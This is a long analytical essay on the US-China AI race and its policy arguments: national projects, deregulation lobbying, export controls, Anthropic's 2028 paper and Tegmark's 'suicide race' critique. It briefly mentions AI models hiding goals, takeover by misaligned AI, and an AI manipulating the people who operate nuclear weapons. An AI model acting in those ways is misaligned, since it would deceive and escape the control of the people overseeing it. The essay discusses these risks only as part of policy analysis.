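A lead in AI can start a war if people wrongly believe it is decisive. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength, and a government might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces. Fear of a disarming strike could also make a country quicker to launch its missiles, even if no such strike was possible.

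### Whether America would spend its lead on safety

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research depends on this willingness. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or hidden goals is of little use if its developers will release it whatever the tests find, and racing rewards developers who do so.

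Racing to get the lead also leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Suppose America could reach superintelligence in four years at an ordinary pace or in two by racing. If racing gave it a six-month lead and it spent all of that on safety, researchers would have two and a half years instead of four. Aschenbrenner could answer that China might get there in two and a half years whatever America did, in which case America couldn't take four years and still get there first. That answer would rely on premise 3, that the rival is racing and won't stop.

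Even perfect alignment would remove only the first of five dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that eventually breaks society down, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems under the pressure of competition. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%, and removing one would reduce it only to about 19%. Governments would need laws, treaties and public debate to deal with much of the rest. AI researchers can't speed up that work very much, and the secrecy of a national project would hinder it.

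In a reply to Aschenbrenner, Rendall and colleagues say they think he assumes America could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. He also assumes Washington would want such rules. The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance", but Rendall and colleagues say it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

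They would rather see America share its safety research, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. America benefited when Soviet weapons became harder to misuse, and both America and China would benefit if the other's superintelligence were under control. But some alignment methods might also make AI more useful, and an American government that believed it was in a race would be reluctant to share those.

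### The German bomb and the missile gap

Aschenbrenner describes the atomic bomb as a danger that some people rightly foresaw but officials recognised too late. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about it, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilárd. *Situational Awareness* recounts that Enrico Fermi then received only $6,000 for his research, and that the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The bomb's later history is less favourable to the case for a national project.

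Szilárd reasonably feared that Germany would build the bomb first, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. American investigators found evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that Germany had given up. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. By then Szilárd had organised a petition to restrain the bomb's use.

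The fear of a German bomb was a much stronger reason to start the Manhattan Project than to finish it. By late 1944 the project had acquired other purposes, including defeating Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union, and its scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. A superintelligence project would also acquire other purposes once Congress had spent trillions of dollars on it. Evidence that China wasn't racing might come too late to stop the project.

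America then had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, which brought much of eastern Europe under communist rule during that time. Soviet spies had stolen important secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its fences and censors, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The monopoly was shorter and less useful than a believer in decisive advantage would have expected, although America had few bombs at first and its leaders chose not to use them against Moscow.

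In the second episode, the rival was real, but the Americans wrongly believed they were behind. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials believed it was also building long-range missiles much faster than America was. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, believed in it too and worked urgently to deter a Soviet surprise attack. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that America was ahead. Ellsberg wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the Soviet Union had four such missiles when America had about forty.

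America continued its build-up and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew how far behind he was, and in 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead thus contributed to an arms race and to a crisis that nearly ended in nuclear war. Haydn Belfield's essay on Szilárd and Ellsberg discusses both episodes, which show how intelligent, well-meaning people can be wrong about a race they are taking part in.

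Neither episode proves that Americans are wrong about China. Germany had no bomb to inspect, whereas anyone can use Chinese AI models and compare them with American ones. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence. Satellites settled the argument about missiles because missiles were visible from above. They can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what a company is training inside it.

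The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in other ways too. The government created that project and owned its results, and there was no market for atomic bombs. AI companies already have customers, investors and laboratories, so progress would continue without a national project. The Manhattan Project also had a clear goal, to build a working bomb, while AI may pass through many stages, and nobody is certain which one matters.

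The bomb couldn't pursue goals of its own, either. Its makers worried that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than take that chance. The physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate that the fire would not spread, but nobody knows how to do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

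## The race with China as an argument against regulation

The US government never started Aschenbrenner's project. The rivalry with China has served a more ordinary purpose, as an argument for leaving technology companies alone. Companies were making that argument before most of Congress had heard of AGI.

On 10 April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked with the Trump campaign, had secretly collected data on 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes in the law might prevent a repeat. In the part of his answer reproduced in Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, Zuckerberg said companies should need special consent for face recognition but must still be free to innovate there, "or else we’re going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking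 up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". *Senator Sullivan* (2018), a transcript published by the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, records him saying that he isn't the type of person who thinks all regulation is bad. Congress had not passed a general privacy law before anybody mentioned China, and it did not pass one in the years that followed. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up the company anyway in 2020.

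By 2024 companies were citing the race with China to oppose AI safety rules. California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill to make companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. According to Transformer, Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law.

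### What companies asked for in 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Its message to the new president, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, was "America must win the AI war." The accompanying letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, was less hostile to regulation than the slogan suggests. Wang wanted regulation to proceed sector by sector, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for testing AI systems. He also wanted cheap energy, a review of rules affecting the AI workforce, government data that AI could use by 2027, and more federal spending on computing power and data. More spending on data would have suited Scale, which sold data. In April, Wang also urged members of Congress to avoid a patchwork of state rules, The Japan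 Times reported.

OpenAI (2025) addressed state rules first in the proposals it submitted on 13 March, when the administration was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. It counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. It proposed exempting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they volunteered to work with federal officials on testing and security. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that part of the incentive should be that "you don’t have to go through the state stuff", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025).

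In its submission, OpenAI argued that China gains from "regulatory arbitrage", because American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also argued that American laboratories should be free to train on copyrighted books and articles, because Chinese laboratories would do so regardless of American law. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every proposal. Other companies made similar requests, and Just Security lists federal pre-emption (overriding state laws with federal law) among the main themes of the comments.

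Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May. In his announcement, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sam Altman, one of the witnesses, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also said she wanted to beat China. The parties disagreed about how to do so, and Democrats were more likely to say that well-designed rules would help.

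The administration published the Action Plan in July. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes the plan's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, build AI infrastructure faster, buy more AI for the government and discourage states from regulating it. This covered much of what Wang and OpenAI had asked for, and in October OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was pleased. But Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, before any of these submissions, so the companies were mostly asking for things the president already favoured.

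OpenAI didn't get its two most distinctive requests. Only Congress could override state laws, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote, and the White House later left the copyright question to the courts.

### The attempts to override state laws

Congress had already tried to override the states. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said America would lose the AI arms race without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it.

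In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The following month David Sacks, his adviser on AI, warned that too much pessimism about the technology could make America lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and to leave oversight of AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one (Jones Day, 2026, *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*). Congress had rejected a similar request less than a year before.

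Some in the industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. Such a fund can influence legislators before it spends anything, because anyone considering sponsoring an AI bill knows about it.

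By 2026 the argument had spread to data centres, which many Americans didn't want near their homes. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, called China "an all-purpose bogeyman against slowing down". WIRED had reported that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on AI's dangers, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, accused American lawmakers of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

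### The missing premise

The goal of keeping China from leading in AI is a reason to oppose safety rules only if those rules would slow American companies enough to affect who leads. Cruz and OpenAI took for granted that they would.

Without that premise, fear of China can just as easily justify more regulation. Export controls on chips are regulation, and the Biden administration tightened them because of China. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that treating AI as a national security matter also encourages the government to review and even license American models. Aschenbrenner argued that a government that really believed AI would decide the next war would hardly leave its development to companies that answer to shareholders.

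The argument also assumes that a small delay in developing AI would matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that competition over an ordinary technology has no finish line, since every developed country ended up with electricity, cars and computers, whoever had them first. He adds that an intelligence explosion fast enough to create a finish line would probably leave nobody in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make both points too. Alexander also accuses some opponents of regulation of inconsistency, because they call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety and a race for survival when someone proposes a delay.

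Some of them could answer that AI might be ordinary enough to control and still give an army an advantage for a few years, as radar did. Alexander concedes that a lead might tip the balance in a badly timed war. On that view, a delay does real harm, and how much harm matters.

### What current safety rules would cost

Alexander tried to estimate it in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. Developers would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

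Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run tests of this kind, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company, which would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25–75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would cost at most 0.1% of that. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total ten times higher, or about 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next.

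America has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If the rules make training 2% more expensive, the same budget buys about 9.8 times as much computing power as China has (10 ÷ 1.02). Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage gives America a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

The same method gives much larger losses under other assumptions:

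| Assumption | Added cost | Remaining advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's upper estimate | 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| The rules cost 10% | 10% | 9.1 times | 2–4 weeks |
| The training run costs only $1 billion | 25% | 8 times | 5–10 weeks |
| Each of fifty states adds a separate 1% | 50% | 6.7 times | 2–4 months |
| Ten rules each raise the cost by 10% | 159% | 3.9 times | 5–10 months |

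The estimate is least reliable where it converts delay into money. If a law made companies wait three months for permission to release a model, they would lose three months however many chips they had. That is up to a quarter of Alexander's figure for America's lead, and half of the six months that Scher and colleagues assume. Nothing on Alexander's list would impose such a wait. He also leaves out proposals to pause AI, because most people who want a pause want it to include China. He admits that even a joint pause could favour China, which could keep improving its chips during it.

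Alexander worries more about rules that discourage Americans from using AI than about rules on training it, because he thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly worse models to work in factories, schools and drones. Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions would have to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Small organisations might decide that AI isn't worth the trouble. But Alexander considers chip exports far more important than either kind of rule, and cites a projection that one proposed change would cut America's advantage to about twofold.

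He also thinks safety rules might help America. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model could erase the whole lead. In his central case, the rules reduce that lead by less than 1%, so lowering the chance of such a theft by one percentage point would make up for the loss. A reporting requirement might not achieve even that, because a company can comply by accurately describing weak security.

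### Whether rules have to slow anyone down

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation", Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that America and China are racing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would make either country more secure. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that building advanced AI first adds more security than haste takes away. He tests these assumptions against published research from several industries.

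Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mainly from Stanford's AI Index. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%. Gaps on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics also nearly closed, even though private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in America and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, published models and researchers who change jobs.

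The gap between American and Chinese models may be narrowing less than test scores suggest, because a test can't show which model is better once the leading ones get nearly every question right. A real narrowing would still be a problem for both sides. A lead gained through deregulation wouldn't last, as Abiri says, but a shorter delay could also put China ahead for a while.

His best evidence on the second assumption comes from China. American companies that complain of racing an unregulated rival are mistaken. Chinese regulators have required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while waiting for approval.

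Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation is harder to accept. He cites IBM's report that adopting data standards cut the time it took to clear data by more than half, but a company choosing its own standards is different from a government imposing them. A survey in which investors asked for regulatory clarity was about digital assets, not AI. In drug regulation, the median American review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but it is not evidence about having no regulator. A review of 58 studies of environmental rules is more relevant. Abiri reports that such rules tended to encourage innovation, though what happened with cleaner engines may not apply to AI.

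Abiri concedes that bad regulation does real damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which America passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering some mortgages and other loans.

On the third assumption, he argues that unregulated AI would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then help more people build biological weapons, and eventually leave countries racing to deploy AGI they can't control. Rivals would get the same dangerous abilities within months. This is the most important part of his case, because it means a country could gain speed by dropping its rules and still end up less safe.

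### Fifty sets of rules

The best argument for overriding state laws is that their combined cost may be too high even if each law is reasonable on its own. A developer has to follow hundreds of bills, and legislators in California have no reason to count the cost of what New York is doing. Large companies can hire lawyers to cope, but a start-up may not be able to. Senator Sullivan raised the same worry about Facebook in 2018, and Zuckerberg agreed that regulation can entrench the companies that are already winning.

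OpenAI's figure of 781 bills overstates the burden, because legislatures pass only a small fraction of what their members propose, and many AI bills have nothing to do with training frontier models. States can also copy one another. If fifty states required the same tests, a company could run them once and send out fifty reports, and the burden would be far below the 50% in the table. Chinese developers also face local variation. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that China's local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, and that the US and China are both moving towards fragmented regulation.

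Where complying with different state laws is a real burden, that justifies a single set of rules rather than no rules. The House's ten-year ban would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place, and OpenAI's plan would have replaced them with a voluntary scheme. The federal bill that Alexander considered, proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, would have overridden state safety laws but kept similar duties to test and disclose. That bill should satisfy anyone who objects only to the differences between state laws.

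### Interested speakers

Transformer's history of the race story draws on a longer study that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They found that since 2017 technology companies had used the story in advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation, often when the companies stood to profit. In 2017, for instance, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, but one official later decided this was a sales pitch.

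This evidence shows who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but not whether they believed it. Transformer acknowledges that some do. Andreessen had political reasons to fear China's government as well as financial reasons to dislike regulation, and Wang could sincerely think the Pentagon needed more data while also wanting to sell data to it. It is also unclear how much the argument achieved. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done, but 99 senators voted against the ban on state laws.

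The critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks behind the Biden administration's export controls. Alexander supports AI safety, and Abiri works for a Chinese university. Neither these interests nor a company's profits are enough to refute the arguments each side makes about China.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. AI companies know better than anyone what a safety rule would cost them, and they have a reason to exaggerate that cost. When OpenAI argued against state laws, it counted the bills but didn't estimate how much money or time compliance would take.

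## Anthropic's 2028 paper and what a lead over China is meant to secure

OpenAI mostly cited China as a reason to remove rules, while Anthropic has cited it as a reason to add rules on who may buy or rent American chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest case for an American lead by a company that also warns of catastrophe. It describes two versions of the near future, one in which American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and one in which it is only a few months ahead.

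The argument begins with repression. A dictator needs people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and some may refuse to do it. Anthropic expects powerful AI to do much of this work, which would remove one of the few limits on repression. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine face recognition with biometric data.

Anthropic also thinks that the country with the best AI will shape the rules for using it and gain a military advantage, because an army could deploy a new ability within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

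The third reason is safety. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to neglect precautions, and it adds that governments would hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic wants the US government to enforce its export controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China against smugglers, and to extend them to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, penalties for distillation, and more promotion of American AI overseas. It thinks these measures could "lock in" a lead of 12–24 months over China.

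Most of this would slow China down rather than speed America up, which makes the paper's argument better than Aschenbrenner's. Building faster would leave American safety researchers less time, whereas denying chips to a rival lengthens the lead without doing so.

Anthropic describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. The contest has four areas: how capable a country's models are, how widely it uses them, how much of the world runs on them, and how well its politics survives the economic upheaval. But Anthropic also expects a lead to grow, because more compute would produce better algorithms and AI would help build its own successors. If the leader keeps pulling away, the contest has something very like a finish line, even if nobody knows where it is.

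### From the "entente" to a buffer

Dario Amodei set out an early version of this plan in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries did better by accepting the offer than by competing. He called the coalition an "entente" and hoped it might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracy's apparent victory that year would last.

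In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which was roughly as good as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and people asked whether export controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry to military use. If it couldn't, only America and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion.

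In January 2026 Amodei published a much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced as a sequel to "Machines of Loving Grace". He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter the stronger side, whose AI might manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He also doubts that a balance of power would be enough, since several governments could each use AI to repress their own people without conquering one another.

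That last fear is a problem for the 2028 paper's argument, because a Chinese government that is 12–24 months behind would get the tools of repression 12–24 months later. In Anthropic's better scenario, abilities that American companies develop in 2028 reach China in 2029 or 2030. A lead might protect other countries from conquest, but inside China it only postpones the danger, unless America uses the time to change what China's government does. In 2024 Amodei had a bargain in mind. In the 2028 paper Anthropic expects a lead to give America leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, but it doesn't describe a deal that Beijing might accept.

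Amodei's January essay does explain how a lead could make AI safer. He thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. But if those countries can't get chips, the democracies gain a "buffer" that lets them build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would manage the race between companies within the democracies.

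Amodei also fears that his own side could misuse AI. He ranks democratic governments second only to China's Communist Party among those who might use it to seize power, and puts AI companies fourth. He would therefore bar democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. The 2028 paper leaves out nearly all of this, which makes its contrast between democracies and autocracies look simpler than Amodei thinks it is. Current Affairs still accuses him of oversimplifying the contrast, and of handing a terrible power to "the world's most lethal military machine".

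### Why a large compute gap produces a short lag

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Yet it describes American models as "at least several months" ahead of China's.

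Other estimates are similar. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind in January. It also quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks no country is close enough to America in building data centres or making chips to worry the Trump administration. Scott Alexander put America's existing advantage in compute at about tenfold. If China has a tenth of the compute, it seems strange that it is only about six months behind.

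The Huawei figures measure only what one Chinese company makes. Chinese laboratories also use Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in, or rented in other countries. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia.

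The gap between individual laboratories is also smaller than the gap between national totals. Several American companies compete for the larger American stock of chips and use many of those chips to serve customers. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips at the start of 2025, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many.

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. A follower with half the leader's compute can therefore match the leader's current model in about six months by waiting for the cost to halve. If the leader has *g* times as much compute, the wait is log *g* ÷ log 4 years. The wait is shorter if the follower is also buying chips. If its compute triples every year, its effective resources grow twelvefold a year, and the wait falls to log *g* ÷ log 12 years.

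| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if the follower's compute stays the same | Lag if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 11 times | 21 months | 12 months |
| 25 times | 28 months | 16 months |
| 50 times | 34 months | 19 months |

The first two rows roughly fit what Amodei saw in early 2025, when he judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The elevenfold row fits the lead of 12–24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The model is crude, because it ignores differences in skill and assumes that the follower learns about every gain in efficiency, which becomes less likely as American companies publish less. But it shows why even an elevenfold advantage in chips may amount to a lead of only a year or two. By this model, Anthropic's policies would have to reduce Chinese laboratories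 from a third of an American laboratory's compute to about a tenth, which would mean cutting off most of the chips that they now smuggle or rent.

Distillation shortens the lag further. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts and train their own models on American models' answers, which saves them much of the cost of finding out what works. The method can bring a follower close to the leader but can't easily carry it past, because the answers come from a model that already exists. Each American release also gives Chinese laboratories new answers to train on. A company could protect its lead by restricting who uses its best models, but it would lose revenue. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

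Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, replied to the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questions whether Anthropic should complain about distillation after paying $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation works. He also raises a more practical concern, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic defines these attacks so broadly that a law based on its definition could hurt American developers too.

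### What Washington sold and what it restricted

The Trump administration has followed only some of Anthropic's advice. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), the H200 was more than two years old but still powerful enough to train large models, and it would be the most advanced AI chip Chinese customers could legally buy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Amodei called the idea "crazy" and likened it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

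Nvidia argues that limits on sales will create long-term competitors and reduce American influence. This is reasonable if the competition lasts for decades, because the strength of each country's chip industry in 2040 would then matter more than any model from 2027, but it is a poor argument if the next two or three years are decisive. Amodei would oppose the sales even on a longer timescale, since he thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells it. Anthropic points out that Beijing was subsidising chipmakers years before the controls began. But chipmakers also need customers, and a ban on foreign chips guarantees them some.

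In November the government closed one of the loopholes described in Anthropic's paper. American law had covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, released a rule to prevent this, and it took effect three days later. In its press release BIS (2026) called the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", since "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

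Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and to groups of linked data centres. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for recipients with American headquarters. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days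 to get permission.

Seven hundred and fifty chips is 1.5% of DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025, so no Chinese company could train a frontier model under the limit. But 750 H100s could do the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 in two to four months, by the same rough calculation that gave sixteen H100s two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

How strict the rule is will depend on the officials who apply it, because they will consider licences for data centres case by case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it "does not ban US chips". The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, but the new controls are similar enough that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats them as its successor. Within a year, the administration had moved to sell China H200s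 and had restricted Chinese companies from renting the same chips in neighbouring countries. A government might do both if it wanted to be paid for access to its chips and to decide who got it, but it would be unlikely to do so if it shared Amodei's fears.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark, who has led AI safety research at MIT since 2017, thinks the entente is a delusion because it assumes that the winner will control what it has built. He expects people to build AGI before they learn how to control it. He calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks that if a coalition scales quickly, China is virtually guaranteed to do the same, and both will then neglect safety. He says Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differ from him only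 in predicting that they will keep control of it.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as designing medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to quantify the risk of losing control, as jet engine makers do for engine failure, and they couldn't build it until that risk was low enough. Tegmark expects China to adopt such standards for its own sake, just as it regulates drugs. The two countries could then align their rules and press everyone else to follow.

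If AGI is as uncontrollable as Tegmark thinks, every government has a selfish reason to ban it at home. But governments would have to believe this, and one that saw only a 10% risk of losing control might build it anyway. One of Tegmark's readers pointed out that the best strategy is for governments to reach an agreement, which is different from staying out of the race.

Amodei thinks agreement is out of reach because AI is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. The claim about enforcement is in tension with his case for export controls. He believes that powerful AI needs millions of chips, that only a few companies outside China can make good ones in quantity, and that a million chips would be hard to smuggle. If so, inspectors enforcing a halt could count chips as well as customs officers could. MIRI's draft agreement relies on these same facts. Amodei could still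 reply that China would never let the inspectors in, but that is a prediction about Chinese politics rather than a problem with counting chips.

Another reader thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it, far above his estimate of doom. Amodei hasn't given such a figure, but the guess would explain a lot. Suppose both outcomes are equally bad, and the entente raises the chance of losing control of AI from 15% to 25%. If it also cuts the chance of lasting authoritarianism in the remaining cases from 60% to 20%, the total chance of disaster falls from 66% to 40%. If it instead cuts that chance from 10% to 3%, the total rises from about 24% to 27%, and Tegmark is right.

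### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Amodei's buffer improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down, and the 2028 paper recommends nothing that would make American companies do so. A two-year lead over China wouldn't relieve the pressure on Anthropic from OpenAI and Google, which are much closer. It also wouldn't trigger Anthropic's main promise to delay a dangerous model, which applies only when no competitor, American or foreign, is close. In his January essay, Amodei counted on laws to manage this domestic race, but the paper's list of policies leaves them out. He returned to the problem that September. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and the theoretical work on AI races has mixed results.

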